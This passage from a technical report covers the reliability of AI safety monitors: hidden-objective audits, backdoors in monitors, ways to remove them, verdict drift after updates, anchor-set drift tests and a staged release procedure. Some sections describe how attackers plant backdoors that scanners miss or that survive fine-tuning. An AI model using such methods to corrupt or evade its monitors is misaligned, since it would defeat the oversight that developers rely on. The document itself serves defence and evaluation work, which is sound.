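In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic organised one in 2025, with four teams searching for a hidden objective in a language model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The objective affected many of the model's ordinary answers, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably have been harder to find.

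A developer could run a similar exercise on its own monitor by making 20 copies of version 2, planting harmless triggers in ten of them and asking auditors which copies have them. The clean copies matter because auditors who know that every model has a backdoor can keep searching until they find something suspicious. Even if the auditors found all ten triggers, their true miss rate for this kind of backdoor could be as high as 26%, by the same 95% calculation as before.

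### Why proofs of impossibility and working scanners can both be right

The theorems show that an attacker can construct certain backdoors that no efficient test will find, but not that every backdoor is this hard to detect. Poisoned examples usually leave traces because the attacker relies on training to create the backdoor and can't control exactly how the weights change. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by poisoning data would not meet their definition of undetectable.

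*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that looks for the trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On two small language models, the method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when an attacker had prepared for the method, it recovered no part of the trigger in 16 attempts, and the preparation didn't make the backdoor less effective.

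Khilar's attacker had to control the training process and alter part of the model directly. A data vendor can't do this, and an exact replay would expose an insider who did, unless the changes were in the declared recipe, where reviewers could see them. Replay and a public seed make scanners more useful because they force a saboteur to rely on poisoned data, the kind of attack that scanners handle best. This doesn't help with a base model from another company if nobody can replay its training. It also doesn't stop a corrupt compiler from inserting a backdoor after training.

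### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Because detection is unreliable, Goldwasser and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both recommend work on methods that disable a backdoor without first finding it. One option is to smooth the classifier's verdicts. Instead of scoring an input x once, the developer adds random noise z several times and averages the results:

s(x) = average of h(x + z)

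If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the averages with and without the trigger will be almost the same. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this defense works for changes up to a limit set by the amount of noise. An attacker who knows the limit can design a trigger that exceeds it. More noise raises the limit, but too much makes the classifier useless.

It isn't possible to add a little noise to a word in the same way, so the closest equivalent for a guard model is to reword each request before scoring it. Rewording could break up a trigger that is an exact phrase, but it would hardly affect one that is a subject or a style. Tong and colleagues advise against altering the text a judge evaluates, because this could be unfair to honest participants.

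Further fine-tuning sometimes helps, but Choudhary and colleagues found its effect on their backdoors inconsistent. Eggen and colleagues tried five established defences, including removing inactive units and adding noise to the weights, and none disabled their backdoor without ruining the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it. A developer would probably notice, because fine-tuning would also fail to teach the monitor anything new.

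Results on language models are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which latent adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. This method teaches a model to behave well while the trainer deliberately disturbs its activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the activations of two language models into simpler features and suppressed a harmless backdoor by switching some of them off. The features that best recognised the trigger did not always control the response, so a developer who removed only those features might leave the backdoor working.

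For judges, Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which means averaging the weights of two models. They merged a judge that scores single answers with one that chooses between two answers. The attack's success rate fell to nearly 0%, and the merged judge performed as well as the best comparable ones. Averaging also takes very little computation. If both judges start from the same base weights θ₀, and fine-tuning changes them by d₁ and d₂, the merged weights are

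θ₀ + (d₁ + d₂)/2

Merging therefore halves whatever each round of fine-tuning added but leaves the base model's weights unchanged. It should help most against a backdoor that came from one judge's training data, and is less likely to remove one that both judges inherited.

Because the developer doesn't know the trigger, it can't test directly whether any of these methods has worked. It can plant a harmless trigger beforehand and check that the method removes it, though a saboteur's backdoor may be harder to remove. Each method also changes the monitor's weights or how it reads its input, which can alter its verdicts on ordinary requests, so the developer has to test the resulting monitor as a new version.

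## How much does an honest update change a monitor's verdicts?

Version 2 of the guard model could pass every check described so far and still disagree with version 1 on many requests, because ordinary training changes verdicts too. The developer needs to know how much disagreement is normal before treating it as a warning sign. Experiments on judges, guard models and activation probes suggest that honest updates often change verdicts a lot, and that an average can hide most of the changes.

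### What can change in a judge's scores

Developers often assume that a newer judge will be stricter. To test this, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt and settings. The proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences, so human reviewers had already assessed them.

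They describe a judge's score for a proposal as

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on criteria such as evidence and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a number on the scale. An update can change any of these parts.

- If only b changes, the scale's origin moves. Every total rises or falls by the same amount and the proposals keep their order, so the developer can correct the change by moving the threshold.
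- If w changes, some proposals overtake others. No formula can turn the old scores into the new ones, because two proposals that used to have the same score may now have different ones. The developer has to score everything again.
- If g becomes flatter, the scale loses resolution and proposals of different quality get the same score. No threshold can then separate them, so the developer shouldn't use the new judge for this task.

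The three updates were between models with 24 to 31 billion weights, and each mainly showed a different kind of change. The table gives changes in the mean score in standard deviations (SD). Turnover is the share of the old judge's top 30% that the new judge would replace.

| Update | Change in mean score | Turnover in top 30% | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Origin |
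| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be zero) | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | Resolution |

After its update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could barely tell one proposal from another. Its mean shifted only slightly more than Qwen's, and a developer who looked only at the mean might adjust the threshold and keep using it as a judge.

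Mistral 3.2 still wrote specific reasons for each score and, when asked to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The model lost this information only in the last step, when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same update caused no such collapse when the models reviewed code. A test on one task with one prompt therefore can't show that a new judge works on another task or with another prompt.

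Two opposite changes largely cancelled out in Gemma's mean score. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third. These changes were probably an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than the other five judges' scores did.

Even Qwen's update shifted the scores of different proposals by different amounts. Zhang and Yang fitted the best straight-line formula for converting old scores into new ones, and it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in those shifts.

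Some of the turnover in the table is noise. When Mistral 3.1 scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. In a separate comparison that accounted for this noise, the version change added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's figure of 59% is especially unreliable because most of the scores are tied, so the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties.

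The differences do not seem to arise because the newer models know more. When the researchers gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely narrowed, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. The two versions were therefore weighing the same information differently. Another language model then compared their written reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. With Qwen, the old and new reasons were essentially the same in 46% of cases, so only the score had changed. The share was 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, where the new version had usually found different defects.

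Commercial judges also shifted in both directions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 220 proposals, and with a pass mark of 6, the two versions gave opposite verdicts on 33% of them. DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its cheaper "flash" model on 48 proposals. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to identify the kind of change before a new judge goes into use.

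### Why the threshold matters

How many verdicts a shift changes depends on the threshold. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and an update makes every score 0.33 SD more lenient, as Qwen's did on average. If the judge passes half of all cases, about 13% of verdicts change. A monitor on ordinary traffic might instead flag only the most suspicious 0.1%. After the same shift it would flag about 0.03%, losing roughly two thirds of its alarms. Only 0.07% of all verdicts would have changed, so the 99.9% agreement between versions would make the update look harmless.

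Lowering the threshold would restore the old flag rate, but the monitor would flag the same requests as before only if the update had not changed how it ranks them.

### Essay grades before and after an update

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five updates on a more familiar task, grading essays. The judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and Sunkavalli compared the results with published grades from human markers. The agreement measure in the table is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

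| Update | Change in mean grade | Change in agreement with human grades (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points stricter | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points stricter | −0.013 to +0.030 |

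Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis that drift would be silent, meaning that an update would change a judge's strictness but keep its agreement with human markers within 0.02 of the old value. All five updates changed strictness by more than chance could explain. But the hypothesis failed because agreement also clearly changed in four cases, and the fifth was inconclusive.

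This is good news for developers who track that measure of agreement, but another common measure, correlation with human grades, would not have revealed the largest shift. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average grade fell by 133 points. Correlation doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every grade by the same amount. If a school had switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its grades would have dropped by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well.

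The exact figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering, because Sunkavalli limited each response to 100 tokens. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so a change in the serving software could have contributed to a shift. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so a team that uses a judge hosted by another company may lose the chance to record its verdicts if it hasn't already done so.

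### Guard models after harmless training

Fine-tuning can change a guard model's verdicts on subjects that don't appear in the new training data. A training step that reduces the loss L moves the weights by −η∇L, and so changes the score s(x) of some other request x by about

Δs(x) ≈ −η ∇s(x) · ∇L

The change in the score for x is zero only if the two gradients don't overlap. The monitor uses many of the same weights to score a cooking question and a request about explosives, so their gradients usually overlap to some degree. The loss doesn't penalise a wrong new score for x unless the training data contains requests like x.

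Chatbots have this weakness too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety training.

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on the same harmless examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, the largest change for a guard model. WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%, but LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%.

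Keyword scoring is poorly suited to LlamaGuard-3 because it counts refusals, while LlamaGuard-3 is meant to label requests as safe or unsafe. Before any fine-tuning, the keyword search counted only one of its 20 replies as a refusal and 18 as ambiguous. A guard model that classified every request correctly could score close to zero. A better test would compare each model's labels for harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning.

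The small number of prompts matters less for Granite Guardian. It refused in none of 20 attempts, so its true refusal rate was probably below 14%, still far from 85%.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because specialised training concentrates a guard model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a few directions among its activations. This makes classification efficient, but fine-tuning can destroy the distinction by disturbing those directions. In Granite Guardian's last layer, 77% of the change in the activations was along the directions they had identified beforehand as separating the two classes.

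A numerical fault that left Granite Guardian with blank activations could also explain its result. After fine-tuning, the distance between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, as were three other measures of its internal structure. Such a fault would produce these zeros, as well as the model's 20 replies, none of which was recognisable as either a refusal or an answer. In that case, the result would be better evidence of one failed training run than of how guard models forget.

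A larger, more informative test of WildGuard used four public collections of harmful prompts. The share of prompts that drew a harmful reply, as graded by LlamaGuard-3, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. This test again treated WildGuard as a chatbot, but the rise appeared in all four collections. The change varied by subject, with the share rising from 10% to 40% for malware prompts and falling from 10% to zero for fraud prompts. These categories seem to have contained only about ten prompts each, so the subject figures are very rough.

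To prevent such damage, Hossain and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × movement along the directions that separate harmful from harmless

The penalty's weight, λ, sets how strongly training protects the old distinction, and it rises when the two goals conflict. With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% instead of 0%. WildGuard's share of harmful replies fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

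Version 2 in the running example is less at risk than these models. Its 50,000 examples are all requests labeled harmful or harmless, so training continues to reward it for classifying requests, while the general chat instructions in the experiment rewarded a different task. The main danger for version 2 is that its verdicts will shift on subjects the new examples don't cover. The engineers can reduce this danger by including some of version 1's training examples on those subjects, so that changing the old verdicts raises the loss.

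### Probes that stay the same while the model changes

Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then compressed or fine-tuned the models in twelve ways to see how often this spoiled the unchanged probes. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were 2,520 tests, one for each combination of model, probe task, layer, update and training sample.

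Only 1.9% of the tests on compressed models showed a large drop, which Duan defined as a fall of at least 0.05, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also pushed about one probe in seven below 0.70, a level Duan considers unusable, while no probe fell that low after compression.

The sample is smaller than it looks because the tests overlap heavily. Three of the seven fine-tuned versions of each model were near-duplicates of three others, made to check whether the way of storing the new weights mattered. It didn't, and nearly the same probes failed either way. The contrast between compression and fine-tuning is too large to be an accident of this design, but the exact percentages come from only four different rounds of fine-tuning on two small models.

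Compression is designed to preserve a model's outputs, which apparently keeps its activations similar too. Fine-tuning isn't designed to do this and can rearrange the activations. How much this harms a probe depends on what the probe detects. The table covers all of Duan's updates, including compression.

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
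|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The last column matters most for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. At that setting, the detection rate of probes for high-stakes situations fell by almost 12 points, although their AUROC barely changed.

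A probe scores an activation x by computing w·x, which measures how far x lies along the direction w. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by an angle θ. The model still distinguishes the two as clearly as before, but the gap between them along w shrinks to cos θ times its old size. Take a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 whose scores for each class are normally distributed with the same spread. If θ is 45 degrees, its AUROC falls to 0.88, but the share of harmful requests it catches at a 1% false alarm rate halves, from 50% to 25%. If the average score of harmless requests has also moved, the old threshold will no longer give a 1% false alarm rate.

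In Duan's results, new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, which is consistent with the signal having moved rather than disappeared.

Repairing a probe may not even require new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map A that converts the new activations x′ back into approximately the old ones x:

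A(x′) ≈ x

The old probe then takes A(x′) as input instead of x′. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by Duan's standard, which was to recover at least half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, but the results were often much better. Probes for private information, for example, returned to about 0.86, the same as before the updates. The method failed when Duan deliberately mismatched the old and new activations, so the map did depend on pairing activations from the same prompt.

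To use this repair, the developer must still be able to run the old model. The map also becomes part of the monitor, so the developer should hash and test it along with the probe's numbers.

### Portable probes

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to build probes that need no repair. A model's activation may have thousands of coordinates, and these mean different things in different models. They instead describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred reference examples, a₁ to aₖ:

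r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

Every model can process the same reference examples, so the same probe can take r(x) from any of them as input. The method usually joins the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so no one has to choose a layer.

Fine-tuning two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples about refusing harmful requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes more than that of portable ones. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale and portable probes lost 3 to 4. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points and portable probes lost about 1 point or less.

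Much of the portable probes' advantage may come from combining six layers, and an ordinary probe that read all six might also have lasted longer. Portable probes that read only one layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning also may not simply rotate all activations together. If it did, recomputing the reference examples with the updated model would keep every angle the same, but recomputing them brought no consistent benefit and sometimes made the portable probes worse.

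These losses also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of probe types. Both studies used the same collection of unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes. In Duan's experiments, at most 12% of the probes for this task lost 5 points or more after fine-tuning, but ordinary probes in the newer study lost about 5 points or more on average. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, so a probe that still performs well after one update may not do so after the next.

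Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder still. An ordinary probe moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on factual questions and was unreliable on questions about safety. Portable probes for unsafe replies reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another after such a move, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for portable probes trained on the model itself. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the models used to develop the probes, they reached only 0.58 and 0.67, though the 0.58 is imprecise because the model gave very few unsafe replies.

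A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem performed barely above chance on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79, so the activations contained predictive information that the transferred probe missed. A developer who moves a portable probe to a new base model still needs some labelled examples from that model to check whether the probe works.

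How well a probe holds up as the model changes also depends on the probe's design. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe, trained partway through a model's pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the finished model, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly, so the result may not apply to probes that detect harm.

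### How far this applies to leading laboratories

The evidence on judges applies most directly, because it includes commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced them, but customers who used them as judges went through these same updates. The results may not carry over to monitors, because grading essays and proposals is unlike deciding whether a coding agent may run a command. Mistral's collapse on one task but not another shows how much the task can matter. We therefore can't use the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to predict how many more actions OpenAI's Auto-review would deny after a change of model, but the shift is a good reason to measure the difference before switching.

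For guard models, the open-model experiments are limited more by their training data than by model size. Granite Guardian, WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3 have 2 to 8 billion weights, which is plausible for a classifier that has to run on every request. But the experiments trained them on general chat, which is much more disruptive than retraining a guard model on thousands of new examples of the same task, as Anthropic did in August 2026. The experiments therefore can't show how much such an update changes verdicts, but they do show that a developer shouldn't skip the tests just because the new data is harmless.

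The probe experiments are the furthest from practice, because laboratories monitor much larger models and change them far more between versions than a few hundred fine-tuning examples would. Ordinary probes degraded less on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the 3-billion-parameter one. This might mean that larger models are more stable, but two sizes don't establish a trend, and more extensive training could move the activations further.

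A laboratory with labelled examples can retrain its probes whenever it releases a new model. Probes are more likely to be outdated when nobody treats a change as a new release, for example when a provider lets customers fine-tune a model and keeps running the original probes on every customer's version. Duan's results suggest that the probes need to be tested on each of those versions, even if the customer's training data has nothing to do with safety.

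## How can developers catch drift and decide whether to release an update?

An update made in good faith can change many of a monitor's verdicts, and new kinds of traffic can make an unchanged monitor less accurate. A developer can detect both problems by comparing the monitor's verdicts with two sets of human labels. A fixed set of old labels shows whether the monitor has changed, and new labels from current traffic show whether it is still accurate. The developer also has to decide how much change to accept, preferably before seeing any results.

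### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed set of human-labeled items that the developer re-scores with the monitor to see whether the monitor has changed. Changes in traffic can't affect the result, because the items and their labels stay the same.

Between releases, a guard model running the approved weights should give each anchor the same score every time, apart from rounding, so any larger change needs an explanation. Rented judges are harder to check for drift because their answers often vary at random and every call costs money. Li designed a test for companies that score their own product with such a judge and need to know whether a falling score comes from the product or the judge.

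1. People score 200 anchors on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge scores the same anchors. The gap for each anchor is g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1. The average gap is the baseline q.
2. Once monitoring starts, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five items from the product.
3. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet. A second gambler bets on leniency and uses g − q instead.
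4. The test raises an alarm when any gambler's money reaches a fixed limit.

The size of each bet may depend on earlier anchors but not on the one about to be scored. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so each bet leaves the gambler's money unchanged on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however long the betting goes on. Li used five scoring criteria with two gamblers each and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm overall, so each gambler gets 1% and the limit is 100 units.

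An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a statistics library, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t independent checks as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the chance in a single check. At the usual α of 5%, that chance is just over half after fourteen checks and 92% after fifty. A team that checks a dashboard every day would soon start ignoring it because of the false alarms.

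The betting test takes longer to detect small changes. If the average gap moves by d and individual gaps have standard deviation s, the logarithm of the money grows by about λd − λ²s²/2 per anchor. The best bet is λ = d/s², and the gambler then needs about

n = 2s² ln(100)/d²

anchors to reach 100 units. Halving the change quadruples the wait.

### Deciding whether the product or the judge changed

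Li runs a similar betting test on the product's own scores and combines the two. If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test does, or within a set number of items afterward, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise the verdict is that the product changed. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product test first.

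When both the product and the judge have changed, the rule attributes the drift only to the judge. This makes sense because a team can't measure its product with a judge it no longer trusts.

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, all rated by humans. Each simulated run contained 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which made the scoring slightly more lenient.

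| Number of anchors | How often the judge re-scored one | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With the largest anchor set, the typical delay on chatbot answers was 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors. The rule never attributed the change in scores to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the product test reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. All 60 runs also replay the same version change, so they don't show how often the method would detect other changes.

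In a harder experiment, the judge was instructed to grade more strictly, which made the product look worse. In half of the runs, the product had also become worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 runs on summaries.

Li also tried a common industry method on the same anchors, repeating a significance test on the most recent results. This method raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, compared with about 3% for the betting test.

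The method's main weakness for safety monitors is that it pools all subjects. If a judge changes its standards only for fraud, and 6% of the anchors concern fraud, the average gap moves by only 6% of the change, so by the formula above the test needs roughly 280 times as many anchors. Li chose to pool because separate tests for each subject would leave few anchors in each.

### When the cases change

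A monitor can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied judges that grade shop chatbots for bias, toxicity and unwanted personalisation. They fed each judge 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad answers after the 214th. Each judge's model stayed the same, but software periodically rewrote its prompt to bring the judge's grades closer to human grades.

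The rewriting helped until the mix changed. In one set-up, a small GPT-5.4 model's average error was 58% lower with the rewritten prompt than with the original. Immediately after the change, it was 12% higher than with the original, and by the end of the stream, after more rewriting, it was 25% lower. Most of the other set-ups also recovered only part of their earlier advantage. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect, but didn't establish, that the prompts had become too specialised in the earlier cases. Fine-tuning a guard model on the latest kind of misuse could make it too specialised in the same way.

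Rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors rose worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. But in these experiments the correct grade arrived immediately after every answer. A real developer has to wait for human labels and pay for them, and may never learn about a harmful request that the monitor missed.

Anchors can't detect this kind of drift, because an unchanged judge still gives them the same scores. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. If accuracy falls on the fresh cases while the anchor scores stay the same, the traffic has probably changed. If the anchor scores change too, the developer should investigate the monitor first.

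### A 200-call audit

A developer that knows a new judge is coming can test it before relying on it. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, using 48 anchors of the same kind as the judge's normal work. Theirs were 12 sound research proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The developer uses the audit to answer three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
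| Can the judge still tell good from bad? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less well than repeated rankings by either version alone | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of anchors fall on different sides of the pass mark | Calibrate the scores |

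Calibrating a guard model could mean moving its threshold. Rescoring matters if the developer compares old and new scores, for example to find users whose requests are becoming more suspicious.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them unchanged on two pairs of commercial models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration, which cut the share of conflicting verdicts from 33% to 19% on 220 other proposals.

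These trials used only the thresholds for the first and third questions. If they had also used the second, the result would have been different, and the audit's rule would have required the developer to rescore everything. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the two GPT versions agreed with each other at 0.85, while repeated rankings agreed at 0.89 for the old version and 0.92 for the new one. A rule this strict may call for rescoring after almost every update, so a developer should decide how large a difference in ranking matters for its own use.

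The anchors also gave inaccurate estimates of the size of some changes. They showed GPT-5.5 to be 0.45 standard deviations stricter, while the larger set showed 0.73, and their estimate of Gemma's shift was too large. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to diagnose a judge that still worked properly, but results near a threshold need a larger test. A set that small also provides almost no information about individual subjects, since a monitor covering 20 categories of harm would have only about one anchor for each.

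### Should the developer release version 2?

Suppose the anchor set for the guard model contains 1,000 harmful requests. Version 2 misses 20 that version 1 caught, and catches 15 that version 1 missed. *RADE* measures this kind of change as the share of cases with a different outcome,

D = (20 + 15)/1,000 = 3.5%

and treats it as a list of requests to inspect, since a changed verdict may be an improvement.

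The requests on which the versions agree don't help to decide which is better. If the versions are equally good, each changed verdict is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (20 − 15)²/(20 + 15) = 0.71

A result this large would occur by chance about 40% of the time, and it is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The total alone would give the developer no reason to hold back version 2.

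But suppose 60 of the 1,000 requests concern fraud, and version 2 loses 12 catches there and gains none. The chance of 12 coin tosses all landing the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005

Version 2 has become worse at recognising fraud. The total does not show this because version 2 gained 15 catches and lost 8 on the other 940 requests.

The developer therefore has to test each category separately. But with 20 categories and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail by luck. To correct for this, the developer can divide the threshold by the number of categories. A category then fails only if its p-value is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or lower, and fraud still fails.

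This calculation is valid only if the developer chose the categories beforehand. Someone who looks at the 35 changed verdicts first can nearly always invent a category that contains many losses and no gains. A team under pressure to release could also hide the losses in fraud by merging it with a category where version 2 improved.

Passing such a test doesn't show that a category is safe. Nine losses and no gains among the 60 fraud requests would give p = 0.004 and pass, even though version 2 would lose 15% of the category. The developer should also set a loss limit, for example by having people review any category of 60 requests with a net loss of four or more. If an honest update changes 3.5% of verdicts, with gains and losses equally likely, about 1% of categories this size would reach that limit by chance. With 20 such categories, roughly one honest update in six would need a review,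 which seems acceptable.

If an update loses no catches among 60 anchors in a category, the developer can rule out only loss rates above about 5%. Ruling out loss rates above 1% takes about 300 anchors in that category, again with no losses. The developer should also count new false alarms on harmless anchors, because a version that flagged everything would lose no catches.

In this example, the developer shouldn't release version 2 as it is. Reviewers should read the 12 lost requests and check whether the rules on fraud have changed since people labelled them. If the labels are still correct, reviewers should next check the new training data on fraud, including who labelled it. The engineers can then correct the data and train again, but they should test the result on fraud requests they haven't seen, because the original 60 have influenced their work.

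If the new kinds of misuse are urgent, the developer can run both versions in the meantime and act when either flags a request. This keeps the 15 gains without the 20 losses, but it takes more computing power and produces the false alarms of both versions.

### Plans for updating medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again each time. Healthcare Dive describes one of the agency's examples, an intensive-care alarm that a manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms while detecting at least as many emergencies. Guard models also need updates that reduce false alarms without missing more of what the models are meant to catch.

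FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding. The newer edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

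Several of the 2024 recommendations would suit monitors. Under them, the manufacturer fixes the pass criteria and statistical tests in advance, keeps the test data away from the people who train the model, and states what will trigger retraining. If an update fails and the problem can't be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

The manufacturer also compares each update with the previous version and the original, because small losses add up. If each update lost 2% of the monitor's remaining fraud catches, or about one request in 60, every update would pass, but after ten the monitor would have lost 18% of its original catches. Comparing with the original would reveal this loss, which comparisons between consecutive versions might miss.

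As an exception, the manufacturer may repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the planned change. Repeating a test is reasonable if a server crashed, but a team that repeats tests until one passes has no real pass criteria. A monitor's developer should therefore use this exception carefully, recording every attempt and the reason for each repeat.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas an AI developer may be the only one reviewing its own. People also look for weaknesses in monitors, so a developer sometimes needs to release an update quickly, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June. The plan should include a shorter procedure for emergencies, or staff will improvise one, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its approval rule.

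### A release procedure

A developer could combine these ideas as follows.

1. **Write the plan before training.** It should list the intended changes, the categories, the largest acceptable loss in each and the action that follows a failure. The developer then records the plan's hash, so that nobody can change the criteria unnoticed.
2. **Give the anchors to a separate team.** The engineers send this team each candidate and receive the numbers of gains and losses by category, without the requests themselves. The team should use different annotators from those who labelled the training data.
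3. **Test the complete monitor.** The team runs the compiled program with its final prompt and threshold, and compares it with both the previous version and the oldest trusted one.
4. **Run the two versions side by side.** Version 1 continues to make the decisions while version 2 scores the same traffic. People label a sample of the disagreements and some requests on which the versions agree, because both may be wrong.
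5. **Release in stages and keep version 1 ready.** Rolling back means restoring the old weights, prompt and threshold together, and allowing version 1 through attestation again. The plan should state which results trigger a rollback and who can order one.
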